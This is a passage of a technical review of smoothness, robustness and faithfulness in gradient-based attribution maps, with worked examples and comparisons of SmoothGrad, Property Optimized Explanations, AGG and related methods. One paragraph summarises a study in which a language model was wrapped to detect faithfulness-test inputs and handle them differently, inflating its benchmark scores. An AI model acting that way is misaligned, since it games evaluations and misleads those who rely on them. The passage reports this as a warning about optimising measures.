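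However, LINV depends on the size of the scores. Dividing a whole map by 10 raises its LINV by 2 without changing the picture. LINV's correlation with a third robustness measure, which does adjust for size, was only 0.52 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.17 to 0.23 when ERIG's results were left out. The high correlations may therefore come partly from a shared dependence on size. ERIG's LINV lead of 6.7 to 10.5 points over the next-best method may also come partly from smaller scores.

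A map can also have a higher LINV because it contains less information. Raising ERIG's temperature setting, which spreads the attribution scores more evenly, kept increasing LINV even after the maps became worse at separating relevant from irrelevant pixels. The researchers advise using LINV together with measures of faithfulness.

### Choosing feature similarity

Changing which features count as similar can reverse which of two maps is smoother. Suppose the six scores describe a recording from two sensors at three moments, listed as sensor A, sensor B, sensor A and so on. Linking each score to the same sensor's next score then makes more sense than linking it to the next entry in the list. With these links, the alternating map has a smoothness loss of 0, because sensor A always gets 6 and sensor B always gets 0. The block's loss rises from 72 to 144, because the scores now drop from 6 to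 0 once for each sensor.

For images, the simplest choice is weight 1 for pixels that share a side and 0 for all other pairs. Weights that decrease with distance also work, but the further they reach, the more they penalise broad changes as well as speckle. Setting the weight to 0 across a boundary allows jumps between regions. For example, removing the link between the third and fourth pixels gives the block a loss of 0. The boundaries should come from the image or from a person who has marked the objects, because any attribution map could be made to look smooth if the boundaries came from the map itself.

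Tadesse and colleagues also derive weights from a kernel, a function that describes how strongly two features' scores should be correlated. This has computational advantages, but the weights are the entries of the kernel's inverse matrix with the signs reversed, and some can be negative. For three pixels in a row and a Gaussian kernel one pixel wide, the weight is 1.52 for adjacent pixels but −0.67 for the outer two, so a difference between the outer two lowers the loss. The map (2, 1, 0) has a loss of 0.69, while (0, 1, 0) has a loss of 6.07. Someone who wants a plain measure of smoothness should choose non-negative weights directly.

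**Sequences.** If time steps are unevenly spaced, longer gaps should get lower weights. The end of one recording should not be linked to the start of the next, but for hours of the day it makes sense to link 23:00 to midnight.

**Tables.** Two columns get weight 0 unless something outside the table connects them. For gene data, Erion and colleagues took the weights from a biological network linking genes with related functions. Gradients also depend on each column's units. The gradient for income in pounds is a thousandth of the gradient for the same income in thousands of pounds, so subtracting it from the gradient for age is meaningless until both are on a common scale. One way to do this is to multiply each gradient by the typical spread of its column. Pixels don't have this problem because they all use the same unit.

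### Signs, scale and resolution

Sarpong and Commey define gradient maps both with their signs and as absolute values, and the choice can decide the result. For example, the map (3, −3, 3, −3, 3, −3) has a total variation of 30, but its absolute values are all 3 and have a total variation of 0. Taking absolute values can never increase total variation, or the smoothness loss if its weights are non-negative, so comparing one method's signed maps with another's unsigned maps favours the unsigned ones. Readers need signed scores to see which pixels raised or lowered the output, but absolute scores are enough to show where the network is sensitive.

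For colour images, the question of whether to keep signs arises earlier, when each pixel's red, green and blue scores are combined. If the scores are 4, −4 and 0, adding them gives 0, but adding their absolute values gives 8. Zhang and colleagues use either approach, depending on the kind of picture they want. Averaging over many inputs can also hide signs. Erion and colleagues average each gene's absolute scores before comparing genes, so two genes with scores of 3 and −3 for every patient would count as identical.

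A method could look smooth merely by producing small scores. Halving every score halves the total variation and divides the smoothness loss by four. To prevent this, one can subtract the map's mean from every score, then divide φᵀLφ by the sum of the squared scores. Multiplying all the original scores by the same non-zero number or adding a constant to them does not change the result. Its minimum and maximum depend only on the weights. If every feature is linked to the others, directly or through a chain, they are the smallest non-zero eigenvalue and the largest eigenvalue of L, as *Learning Time-Varying Graph Signals via Koopman* explains.

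For a row of six pixels, the limits are 0.27 and 3.73. The ramp scores 0.29, the block 0.67 and the alternating map 3.33, so the ramp is almost as smooth as a map can be without being flat. The rescaled loss is undefined for a flat map, because it would divide zero by zero. It resembles expected frequency, since the eigenvalues act as frequencies, but it also works for features that do not lie on a grid.

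Mehrpanah and colleagues deal with scale by replacing each score with its rank within the map before they calculate the spectrum. This stops one extreme score from dominating, so (600, 5, 4, 2, 1, 0) becomes identical to the ramp. But ranking also magnifies trivial differences. The map (3.01, 2.99, 3.01, 2.99, 3.01, 2.99), which most people would call flat, becomes identical to the alternating one. Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity to small variations in the gradient and average over 1,000 images to reduce the effect.

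Resolution has a similar effect. Suppose a row of scores falls from 6 to 0 in equal steps. The smoothness loss is 14.4 with 6 pixels but only 0.32 with 224, because each step is smaller. A single sharp drop from 6 to 0 has a loss of 72 at either size. If a straight edge spans the width of a square image, its total variation grows with the number of pixels along it, while the average per pair of neighbouring pixels shrinks. Dividing by the number of pairs therefore does not make results comparable across sizes.

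Comparing maps of the same size is safest. If one has to be enlarged first, researchers should state how they enlarged it, since interpolation makes a coarse map smoother. When Mehrpanah and colleagues repeated their comparison of activation functions on images 46, 64, 112 and 224 pixels wide, the trend was the same at every size, but a peak at middle frequencies became weaker in the smaller images. Networks may therefore keep the same order across resolutions even when their measured values change.

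### Why complexity is a different property

Entropy does not depend on where the scores are in a map, and neither do two other common measures of complexity, the Gini index and the sum of absolute scores. The Gini index is 0 when all scores are equal and approaches 1 when only one feature has a nonzero score. Tadesse and colleagues use the sum of absolute scores. The next table gives all three measures for the six-pixel maps, with natural logarithms for the entropy.

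| Map | Entropy | Gini index | Sum of absolute scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 1.10 | 0.50 | 18 |
| Alternating | 1.10 | 0.50 | 18 |
| Ramp | 1.46 | 0.41 | 18 |
| Flat | 1.79 | 0 | 18 |

None of the three can tell the block from the alternating map, which has five times the block's total variation and smoothness loss.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* shows the same separation in real maps. IDGI, which weights features by their squared gradients, had the highest Gini index on five of six networks, so its scores were the most concentrated. But much of that concentration came from a few isolated, extremely large scores, and the scores around them still fluctuated. SmoothGrad's maps were the most spread out by grey-level entropy, yet they were cleaner by LINV than Integrated Gradients' maps on every network.

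Unlike other complexity measures, JPEG file size depends on where the scores are, but it mixes smoothness with complexity. A map with crisp outlines can produce a larger file than a blurred one even if it is no noisier and uses no more features.

Mehrpanah and colleagues say they may use "smoothness" and "complexity" interchangeably, and they measure both by expected frequency. By this measure, a flat map is the simplest possible, although it is the most complex when measured by entropy.

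Finding a map that is both smooth and simple requires a measure of each property. Together, the two measures favour a compact patch. For example, of all the ways to arrange three 6s and three 0s in a row, the sequence 6, 6, 6, 0, 0, 0 and its mirror image have the lowest total variation.

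## Computing a map with a chosen balance of the three properties

In Property Optimized Explanations, the method of Tadesse and colleagues, the user decides how much faithfulness, robustness and smoothness each matter, and a program computes the map with the best weighted total. Most attribution methods don't let the user set this balance directly. The user picks a method, adjusts a setting such as the width of SmoothGrad's noise, and sees what balance results. An earlier version of their paper, *Directly Optimizing Explanations for Desired Properties* (2024), describes the method and its experiments in detail.

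### Three losses and a weighted sum

The method measures each property with a loss that is zero when the property holds perfectly and grows as the property gets worse. When there are several inputs to explain, input n has gradient gₙ and map wₙ.

- The faithfulness loss is the squared distance between each map and its gradient, ‖wₙ − gₙ‖², added up over all inputs.
- The robustness loss takes every pair of inputs, squares the distance between their two maps, and multiplies it by a weight for how similar the inputs are.
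- The smoothness loss does the same for every pair of features within one map, and adds up the results over all inputs.

The program looks for the maps that minimise one total:

total = faithfulness loss + r × robustness loss + s × smoothness loss

Only the ratios of the weights matter, so the faithfulness weight can stay at 1. The user chooses the robustness weight r and the smoothness weight s.

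Each loss is a sum of squares, so this is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. Because it has no constraints, setting the derivatives to zero gives a set of linear equations. If no similarity weight is negative, these equations have exactly one solution, which is the best set of maps for the chosen r and s.

### The solution for one input

With a single input there are no pairs of inputs, so the robustness loss disappears. The smoothness loss is 2wᵀLw, where L is the graph Laplacian of feature similarity. The total is therefore

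‖w − g‖² + 2s wᵀLw

Its derivative with respect to w is 2(w − g) + 4sLw. Setting this to zero and rearranging gives

w = (I + 2sL)⁻¹ g

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Take the model 6x₂, whose gradient is (0, 6, 0), and give neighbouring pixels a similarity of 1. With s = 0.5, the equations (I + L)w = g are:

```
 2w₁ −  w₂       = 0
− w₁ + 3w₂ −  w₃ = 6
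     −  w₂ + 2w₃ = 0
```

The solution is (1.5, 3, 1.5). The faithfulness loss rises from 0 to 1.5² + 3² + 1.5² = 13.5, while the smoothness loss falls from 144 to 9. The total falls from 0.5 × 144 = 72 to 13.5 + 0.5 × 9 = 18. The flat map (2, 2, 2) is perfectly smooth, but its total is higher, at 24.

Other values of s give other points on the same trade-off:

| Smoothness weight s | Map | Faithfulness loss | Smoothness loss |
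|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 6, 0) | 0 | 144 |
| 0.1 | (0.75, 4.5, 0.75) | 3.4 | 56.3 |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 3, 1.5) | 13.5 | 9 |
| 1.5 | (1.8, 2.4, 1.8) | 19.4 | 1.4 |
| Very large | (2, 2, 2) | 24 | 0 |

The first increases in s reduce smoothness loss a lot while adding little faithfulness loss. Going from s = 0 to s = 0.1 removes 88 units of smoothness loss and adds 3.4 units of faithfulness loss, whereas going from 0.5 to 1.5 removes fewer than 8 units and adds about 6. In general, s is the rate at which the two losses trade off at the solution. At s = 0.5, a further small reduction in smoothness loss increases faithfulness loss by half as much. The weight does not give the percentage by which smoothness loss falls. In the middle row, smoothness has half the weight of faithfulness, but its loss has fallen by 94%.

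The scores add up to 6 in every row. Smoothing preserves the total whenever the weight between each pair of features is symmetric, because it only moves score from one feature to another. This movement gives the outer pixels, which the model ignores, half of the total at s = 0.5.

We can understand what the formula does to larger maps through the eigenvectors of L, which are patterns that L only rescales, each by its eigenvalue v. For three pixels, the patterns are (1, 1, 1) with v = 0, (1, 0, −1) with v = 1 and (1, −2, 1) with v = 3. Patterns that vary faster have larger eigenvalues. Any gradient is a weighted sum of these patterns, and the formula divides each weight by 1 + 2sv. For example, the gradient (0, 6, 0) is 2 × (1, 1, 1) − 2 × (1, −2, 1). With s = 0.5, the weight of the flat pattern stays at 2 and the weight of the spiky one goes from −2 to −2/4 = −0.5, which again gives (1.5,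 3, 1.5).

The method therefore acts as a low-pass filter, which keeps slow variation and removes rapid variation. For a row of six pixels and s = 0.5, it divides the slowest non-flat pattern by 1.27 and the fastest by 4.73.

A low-pass filter also blurs edges. At s = 0.5, the block map (6, 6, 6, 0, 0, 0) becomes (5.67, 5.33, 4.33, 1.67, 0.67, 0.33). If the third and fourth pixels belong to different objects and their similarity is 0, the block does not change. The choice of feature similarity can therefore matter as much as the choice of s.

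### Several inputs at once

With several inputs, the program computes all the maps together, because each map affects how robust the others are. The inputs have a Laplacian of their own, built from the similarities between inputs, with eigenvalues m. Each part of the gradients now has two eigenvalues. One describes how quickly that part varies from input to input, the other how quickly it varies from feature to feature. The solution divides the part by

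1 + 2rm + 2sv

The weight s smooths each map across its features, while r smooths maps across similar images. Consider two nearly identical images with a similarity of 1. The part their gradients share has m = 0, and the difference between them has m = 2. The model 6x₂ has the gradient (0, 6, 0) at both images, so only s can change its maps, however large r is. The model 2·|x₁ + x₂ + x₃| may have the gradient (2, 2, 2) at one image and (−2, −2, −2) at the other. Both gradients are flat, so s has no effect, while r = 0.5 divides every score by 3 and brings the two maps closer together.

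A third model, 6·|x₂|, needs both weights. Its gradient is (0, 6, 0) if the middle pixel is slightly brighter than mid-grey and (0, −6, 0) if slightly darker. With r = 0.5 and s = 0, the two maps become (0, 2, 0) and (0, −2, 0). The smoothness loss of each map drops from 144 to 16, but only because the scores shrank. The middle pixel still has all the score, so a measure that ignores scale would show no gain in smoothness.

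### New inputs and Gaussian processes

The quadratic program needs a fixed list of inputs, which Tadesse and colleagues call the transductive setting. A deployed system often gets requests one at a time, which they call the inductive setting, so it needs a rule that produces a map for any input and stays consistent with the maps for all similar inputs.

They find this rule with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. A kernel specifies how strongly the values at two points vary together, usually more strongly for closer points. Given noisy observations of the function at some points, Gaussian process regression computes the most probable function, including its values at unobserved points.

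Here the unknown function takes an input and returns its attribution map. The observations are the model's gradients at a chosen set of inputs, called the inducing points. Treating these gradients as noisy lets the map differ from them, with a penalty set by the faithfulness loss. The kernel favors robust and smooth maps.

Suppose a model with one feature has a gradient of 6 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 1. With a Gaussian kernel, exp(−distance²/2ℓ²), a length scale of ℓ = 1, a noise variance of 1 and an unknown average score, the most probable function is 3.85 at x = 0, 3 at x = 0.5 and 2.15 at x = 1. The score at 0.5 would still be 3 if the gradient there were 50, because the calculation uses only the gradients at 0 and 1. It is therefore safer to include the input that needs explaining among the inducing points.

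Proposition 1 in the paper links the two settings. It assumes that the inducing points are drawn uniformly from the whole domain and that the similarities are the negated entries of the inverse kernel. According to the proposition, the most probable function then approaches the function with the lowest weighted total as the number of inducing points and the prior variance of the average score both go to infinity. The proof integrates out the unknown average, then rewrites the Gaussian prior as a sum of squared differences between scores. A leftover term disappears as the prior variance grows, and a correction to the kernel is supposed to disappear as the number of points grows.

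This last step assumes that the row sums of the inverse kernel lie between the reciprocals of the kernel's largest and smallest row sums, which is not always true. For a Gaussian kernel with unit length scale on the points 0, 1 and 2, that range is 0.45 to 0.57, but the row sums of the inverse are 0.98, −0.19 and 0.98. The proposition may still be true, but the argument does not prove it for Gaussian kernels. The final statement also omits the factor of one half that the derivation produces in front of the squared differences, so the same weights can mean different things in the two settings.

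Adding inducing points close together can weaken the smoothing, unless the user raises the noise variance to compensate. This happens because a Gaussian process gives observations more weight relative to the prior as they accumulate. For example, with a prior mean of zero and variances of 1 for both prior and noise, the estimate at a point is half the observed value after one observation there, and nine tenths of the average after nine.

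### Similarities that come out negative

For three pixels in a row, the inverse of a Gaussian kernel with unit length scale gives similarities of 1.52 between neighbours and −0.67 between the outer pair. The negative weight's effect depends on the map's shape. At s = 0.5, these weights turn the spike (0, 6, 0) into (1.64, 2.72, 1.64), much as before. But they turn the slope (6, 3, 0) into (5.56, 3, 0.44), while plain neighbour weights turn it into (4.5, 3, 1.5). The Gaussian weights penalise sharp bends but barely change a steady slope. A user may want this, but it differs from requiring similar scores on similar features.

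The length scale also changes the strength of the penalty. Doubling the length scale to 2 raises the neighbour similarity to about 18 and lowers the outer similarity to about −8.9. The same s then penalises the spiky pattern about twelve times as strongly.

The total still has a minimum in these examples, but hand-chosen negative weights may leave it without one. If two features have a similarity of −1 and s is above 0.25, the total falls without limit as their scores move further apart. A simple precaution is to check that L has no negative eigenvalues.

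Tadesse and colleagues also suggest a threshold kernel, which is 1 for points within a set distance and 0 otherwise. With a distance of 1, the matrix for the same three points has an eigenvalue of −0.41. A Gaussian process cannot use such a matrix, because it would imply a negative variance. Their experiments on new inputs used only Gaussian kernels, which avoid this problem.

### When no trade-off is necessary

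If all similarities are zero or positive, the faithfulness loss is zero only when every map equals its gradient. All three losses can therefore be zero exactly when similar inputs have equal gradients, which makes the robustness loss zero, and similar features have equal gradients, which makes the smoothness loss zero.

Tadesse and colleagues say that these three properties and low complexity conflict unless the function is linear. Linearity removes the conflict with robustness but not always the one with smoothness, which remains for the model 6x₂, for example. The table compares four models of three pixels in a row.

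| Model | Linear? | Faithfulness conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) | yes | neither |
| 6x₂ | yes | smoothness |
| 2·\|x₁ + x₂ + x₃\| | no | robustness |
| 6·\|x₂\| | no | both |

Faithfulness and smoothness can agree even when the function is not linear, as in the third model. Any function of total brightness has a gradient with three equal scores, however sharply that gradient changes between images.

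If every pixel connects to every other through a chain of neighbours, a gradient is perfectly smooth only if all pixels have the same score. A model with such gradients everywhere responds only to the total brightness of the image, so every useful image classifier will involve some trade-off between the three properties. Removing links relaxes the condition. For example, if two regions are unlinked, a model that adds 5 times the brightness of one to 2 times the brightness of the other involves no trade-off. In a table with no similar columns, there are no links, so the smoothness loss is zero for any map.

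Adding low complexity makes the condition stricter than the paper suggests. The paper's complexity loss, the sum of absolute scores, is lowest when every score is zero. A map of zeros is faithful only if the model's output never changes, so only constant functions can have a map that is perfect on all four losses. Smoothing with non-negative weights, however, never increases this sum. For example, smoothing (0, 6, 0) into (1.5, 3, 1.5) keeps the sum at 6 but raises the number of pixels with nonzero scores from one to three. A user who wants few highlighted pixels therefore cannot rely on the sum to detect this increase.

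### Experiments with SmoothGrad and LIME

Tadesse and colleagues compared their method with SmoothGrad and LIME on functions with known gradients, such as sums of cubes, sines and exponentials, with three, five and seven features. They also tested the methods on small neural networks trained on tabular data on solar flares, wine quality and customers leaving a phone company. For each method, they varied the settings and plotted one loss against another. The resulting front shows the best value of one property available at each value of the other.

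On sums of cubes, SmoothGrad and LIME stayed faithful but did not become more robust when the researchers widened the noise. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The gradient of x³ is 3x², and averaging it over Gaussian noise with standard deviation δ gives 3x² + 3δ². The added 3δ² is the same at every input, so widening the noise does not change the differences between maps.

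For example, the gradients at x = 1 and x = 2 are 3 and 12. With δ = 1, SmoothGrad gives 6 and 15, which are still 9 apart. Direct optimisation with r = 0.5 and a similarity of 1 gives 6 and 9. Both pairs have a faithfulness loss of 18, but the optimised scores are only 3 apart.

The optimised maps also did better on the small networks. On some of the other functions they only matched SmoothGrad and LIME, but they still offered a wider range of trade-offs. The researchers also tested SHAP, which divides the output among the features by a rule from game theory. SHAP's losses were far higher, but the researchers consider this comparison unreasonable because SHAP's scores are not meant to be gradients. The same caution applies to any method whose scores are contributions to the output instead of rates of change.

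For new inputs, they compared the Gaussian process with the quadratic program, which is given all the test inputs in advance. They used up to 1,000 inducing points and 1,000 test inputs, on functions of three features and on ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. As they added inducing points, the Gaussian process's total loss approached that of the quadratic program exponentially fast. These tests covered only faithfulness and robustness.

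In tests, inducing points placed near the input being explained gave smaller errors than the same number spread over the whole domain, as long as they covered a range at least about as wide as the kernel's length scale. But the program must redo the calculation for each new input when the points are local. Spreading the points out therefore suits a user with many inputs in a small domain, while local points suit images, where the domain is enormous.

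The measured fronts cover faithfulness, robustness and complexity, but not smoothness. The researchers illustrated smoothness only on two photographs, varying r and s and showing the resulting maps beside SmoothGrad's. These maps show that s works as a control, but not how much faithfulness is lost for a given gain in smoothness on a real network. A user can measure this loss on their own model by repeating the three-pixel table with real gradients.

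It is also no surprise that the optimised maps win on these losses, since they minimise the total exactly. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, noticed that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can be optimised directly too. They search for the explanation with the best score using beam search, which builds an explanation step by step and keeps only the most promising candidates. They ask why anyone who believes that such a score represents quality would use a method that does not optimise it. This is a good argument for direct optimisation, but it also means that a win on the optimised losses is little evidence that they are the right losses.

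### Mixing existing maps, or searching for many

AGG, a method from *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, also optimises a map, but without including smoothness. It takes the maps that several existing methods give for one prediction and combines them in a weighted average, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Finding the best weights is again a quadratic program, but with only one unknown per map, so it is small even for large images.

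AGG can optimise for several properties at once by adding their losses with chosen weights. It works with any loss that is the squared distance between a linear function of the map and a target. The smoothness loss has this form, where the linear function takes the differences between neighbouring scores and the target is zero.

The loss of a mixture is guaranteed to equal the weighted average of the individual losses minus a term that measures how much the maps differ. Suppose one method gives (1, 0, 0) and another gives (0, 1, 0). Their smoothness losses are 2 and 4, an average of 3, but the equal mixture (0.5, 0.5, 0) has a loss of only 0.5 because the differences between the maps partly cancel.

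In tests on five image networks, the researchers measured how much each map changed when they slightly altered the input. On VGG16, an older convolutional network, the average change was 0.78 for SmoothGrad, 0.52 for the best single method and 0.42 for the mixture optimised for robustness. Optimising the mixture for faithfulness instead gave 0.64. The robust mixture also had the smallest maximum change on all five networks, which is somewhat stronger evidence than a low average alone, because the program had minimised only the average.

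Tadesse and colleagues object that a mixture is limited by the maps it combines. No mixture of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) gives the third pixel a score, so AGG cannot produce (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), the smoothed version of (0, 1, 0) at s = 0.5, from these two maps. They add that AGG handles each input separately and does nothing to keep the maps of different inputs consistent. AGG is still a reasonable choice for someone who already trusts several methods and wants a compromise between them.

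*Multi-objective Feature Attribution Explanation For Explainable Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces MOFAE, a framework that treats faithfulness, low sensitivity and low complexity as separate goals. It produces a range of explanations with different trade-offs, and the user picks one instead of fixing the weights beforehand. This helps users who cannot say in advance how much faithfulness they would give up. With Property Optimized Explanations, the same user would solve the equations for many values of r and s and compare the results. Across eight datasets, MOFAE achieved higher faithfulness, lower sensitivity and lower complexity than six existing methods.

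### What can go wrong when a measure becomes the goal

Raedler, Tadesse and colleagues, in *Optimizing Explanations* (2025), tested how much the exact form of a loss matters. For a fixed set of inputs, they kept the faithfulness loss the same and changed the robustness loss. The resulting maps could be very different, particularly with many features, which they had not expected. Some maps achieved the requested trade-off but were inconsistent between nearby inputs or otherwise undesirable.

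They trace the problem to losses computed over the whole set of maps at once. For example, suppose a model has one feature, whose gradient is 0 for 99 inputs and 6 for one. If every pair of inputs has a similarity of 1 and r = 0.05, the method divides the differences between scores by 11. The unusual input's score falls from 6 to 0.6, so the map almost hides the one case in which the feature matters. Yet the average faithfulness loss per input is only about 0.3.

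The smoothness loss compares features within one map, so on its own it cannot cause this. But a similar problem can occur within the map, where the total may be low even though one important pixel has changed a lot. Raedler and colleagues recommend developing losses that assess each input individually. Until then, users can at least inspect the inputs whose maps differ most from their gradients.

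*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) raised a language model's faithfulness scores, in some cases close to the best possible, without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary test inputs. It did this by wrapping the model in a simple program that detected the altered inputs used for testing faithfulness and treated them differently. This trick changes the model's behaviour, whereas Property Optimized Explanations changes only the map. But in both cases, a good score is weak evidence of a good explanation if someone has optimised for that score.

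### Setting and reporting the weights

The easiest way to choose the smoothness weight s is to decide how far a score may spread. In a long row of pixels with neighbour similarity 1, an isolated score of 6 drops to 2.7 at s = 0.5, and each neighbour gets 1.0. At s = 10 it drops to 0.67, and the scores on either side fall by only a fifth with each further pixel. A user looking for evidence a few pixels wide needs a weight well below 10. For large s, the distance a score spreads grows roughly with the square root of s, so an image twice as wide needs about four times the weight for the same blur relative to its width.

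Another way to choose the weight is to limit the faithfulness loss. Dividing this loss by the squared length of the gradient gives a relative loss that does not depend on the size of the scores. For (0, 6, 0), the squared length is 36, so the relative loss is 9% at s = 0.1 and 38% at s = 0.5. Someone who will accept at most 10% can use a weight of about 0.1. The weight is best chosen on other inputs first, because someone who tries many values on the image in question may be tempted to keep the map that looks most convincing.

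Multiplying the model's output by a constant does not affect the best r or s, because all three losses change by the same factor. This is no longer true after adding the sum of absolute scores as a complexity loss, so its weight needs readjusting for each model.

The effect of the robustness weight r depends on the number of inputs N. If all N inputs have a similarity of 1 to each other, the method divides differences between their maps by 1 + 2rN. With r = 0.05, this divisor is 2 for 10 inputs and 11 for 100. Dividing the similarities by N keeps the effect the same as N changes, but the other inputs in the batch can still change an input's map. In the example with cubes, the input x = 1 gets a score of 3 on its own but 6 when the batch also contains x = 2.

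Someone publishing or handing over such a map should report:

- the weights r and s, with the faithfulness weight set to 1, and whether the losses count each pair once or twice;
- the rule for feature similarity, including the kernel and length scale if there is one, and whether any weights are negative;
- the inputs that the program optimised together, or the number and location of the inducing points;
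- the three losses before and after optimisation, with the largest change to any single map as well as the average;
- the size of the image and whether the gradients kept their signs;
- the original gradient map, on the same colour scale.

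## Smoothing by averaging gradients or filtering the map

People often confuse two common ways to smooth a gradient map. Averaging, as in SmoothGrad, computes gradients at many slightly different inputs and takes the mean for each pixel. Filtering mixes each pixel's score in a single map with those of its neighbours.

Averaging gradients leaves the map of the earlier model 6x₂ at (0, 6, 0), but makes the maps of 2·|x₁ + x₂ + x₃| more robust. Filtering smooths the first model's map but doesn't make the second's more robust. If each pixel gets half of its own score and a quarter of each neighbour's, (0, 6, 0) becomes (1.5, 3, 1.5), while (2, 2, 2) and (−2, −2, −2) stay the same. Filtering is therefore normally the better choice for smoothness, and averaging is the better choice for robustness. The two can also be combined.

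### How SmoothGrad works

With n noisy copies of the input x, the formula is:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σₖ g(x + εₖ)

Here g is the input gradient and εₖ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for every pixel of every copy. The user chooses σ and n. Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10–20% of the range between the image's lowest and highest pixel values, and saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies.

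Averaging over a small number of copies leaves random error. In the earlier ReLU example, the pixel's gradient alternates between 11 and −9. With wide noise the true average is 1, but each gradient is 10 away from it, so an average over 50 copies is typically off by 10/√50, or about 1.4. Reducing the typical error to 0.1 would take 10,000 copies. If the error differs from pixel to pixel, it looks like speckle. Running SmoothGrad twice with fresh noise shows how much of the remaining speckle is random error, because that part changes between runs.

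Noise can also push pixels outside the valid range. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.2, a pixel at 0.9 exceeds 1 about 31% of the time. The network never saw such values in training, so its gradients there may not be meaningful. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats these samples as a source of noise that SmoothGrad itself adds, puts their share at up to 12.62%, and proposes adapting the sampling to reduce it. People who use ordinary SmoothGrad can count the out-of-range values and lower σ for images with large areas of black or white.

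Several other methods average over noise. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) groups SmoothGrad with NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the network's weights instead of the image, and FusionGrad, which combines the two. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient before averaging, so positive and negative gradients cannot cancel. For the ReLU pixel, it averages 121 and 81 to get 101, whereas SmoothGrad gets 1. A high SmoothGrad-Squared score means that the output is sensitive to the pixel, but it does not show that the direction is fairly consistent, as a high SmoothGrad score does.

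### When averaging makes a map smoother

Tadesse and colleagues say SmoothGrad does not achieve smoothness, while Smilkov and colleagues found its maps more coherent than plain gradient maps. Which is right for a given image depends on whether the speckle moves when the noise changes.

Suppose the gradients of two noisy copies are (0, 6, 0) and (6, 0, 0). Their smoothness losses are 144 and 72, but the average gradient, (3, 3, 0), has a loss of 18. If both copies have the gradient (0, 6, 0), so does the average, and the loss stays at 144.

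More generally, one can split each copy's gradient into the mean gradient, which all copies share, and a deviation from it. Averaging n independent copies gives

expected smoothness loss = loss of the mean gradient + (average loss of the deviations) / n

If the gradient is equally likely to be (0, 6, 0) or (6, 0, 0), the mean gradient is (3, 3, 0) and the deviations from it are (3, −3, 0) and (−3, 3, 0), each with a loss of 90. The expected loss for n copies is 18 + 90/n, which is 108 for one copy, 19.8 for 50, and never below 18.

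Averaging can even make a map rougher. If the original image has the flat gradient (2, 2, 2) but its noisy copies have (0, 6, 0), SmoothGrad replaces a smooth map with a spiky one. A user can check for such problems by calculating the smoothness loss for 10, 50 and 200 copies. If the loss levels off at a high value, the remaining speckle is common to all the copies and only a filter will remove it.

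### What noise does to frequencies

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, explain the effect of averaging in terms of frequency. As the brightness of one pixel changes, the model's output traces a curve that can be written as a sum of waves. A wave of height 1 that repeats ω times over the brightness range has a steepest slope of 2πω, so a wave of the same height that repeats ten times as often adds ten times as much to the gradient. Taking a gradient is thus a high-pass filter, which strengthens rapid variation relative to slow variation.

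Averaging over noise is a low-pass filter. Gaussian noise shrinks each wave by a factor of exp(−2π²σ²ω²), which is close to 1 for slow waves and close to 0 for fast ones. The two effects together give each wave a weight proportional to

ω × exp(−2π²σ²ω²)

This weight rises with frequency and then falls, so SmoothGrad emphasises a band of middle frequencies. It peaks at ω = 1/(2πσ), which is about 1.6 waves over the brightness range when σ is 10% of that range, and about 0.8 when σ is 20%.

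Changing σ can therefore change which pixels appear most important. Suppose one pixel's gradient of 10 comes from a fast wave, while another's gradient of 3 comes from a steady slope. The first pixel ranks higher without noise, but wide noise reduces its score almost to zero and leaves the other at 3. The sign of a score can also change. For example, a pixel on a falling piece of a ReLU network's output can have a gradient of −9 but an average of +1 over wide noise. Integrated Gradients averages along a path, and Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour show that the sign of its scores can also depend on how far the averaging extends.

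They warn that users may be tempted to adjust the settings until a map shows what they expect. They propose instead choosing σ so that the filter best matches the frequencies in the model, or aggregating explanations with a method they call SpectralLens. They developed both for SmoothGrad-Squared, and in their formula for that method, noise also removes fast waves. This cannot hold in general, because squared gradients are never negative and so cannot cancel when averaged. For example, the ReLU pixel's average stays at about 101 however wide the noise is.

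All these frequencies describe variation as a pixel's brightness changes, not variation from pixel to pixel across the image. The output of 6x₂ changes linearly with every pixel's brightness, yet its map is spiky. For images, the theorem by Mehrpanah and colleagues described earlier links rapid variation of one kind to rapid variation of the other, which helps explain why averaging often smooths the map of a photograph.

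### The explanation gap

SmoothGrad's map is the exact gradient of a different model, whose output at each point is the original model's average output over noisy copies of that point. Mehrpanah and colleagues call such a replacement a surrogate. They define the explanation gap as the squared distance between the gradients of the original model f and the surrogate f̃, added up over the data:

explanation gap = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

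This gap is the same as the gradient-based faithfulness loss when the surrogate's gradient is the map. For a ReLU pixel with a gradient of 11, the surrogate's gradient is 1, so the pixel adds (11 − 1)² = 100 to the gap. The raw gradient has a gap of zero because it uses no surrogate.

For SmoothGrad, one can estimate the gap simply by subtracting one map from the other. Many other methods have no explicit surrogate, so the researchers use a proxy, the absolute change in expected frequency:

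proxy = |expected frequency of the raw gradient − expected frequency of the map|

The table gives the expected frequency for each method, with the proxy in brackets. Each value is an average over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000. Imagenette is a small subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it works back through the network, while DeepLIFT and LRP pass shares of the output back by fixed rules.

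| Method | ReLU network, Imagenette | ResNet50, ImageNet | Vision transformer, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | .390 (.000) | .263 (.000) | .222 (.000) |
| SmoothGrad | .286 (.104) | .247 (.017) | .221 (.001) |
| Integrated Gradients | .396 (.007) | .253 (.010) | .221 (.001) |
| Guided backpropagation | .300 (.090) | .294 (.031) | .222 (.000) |
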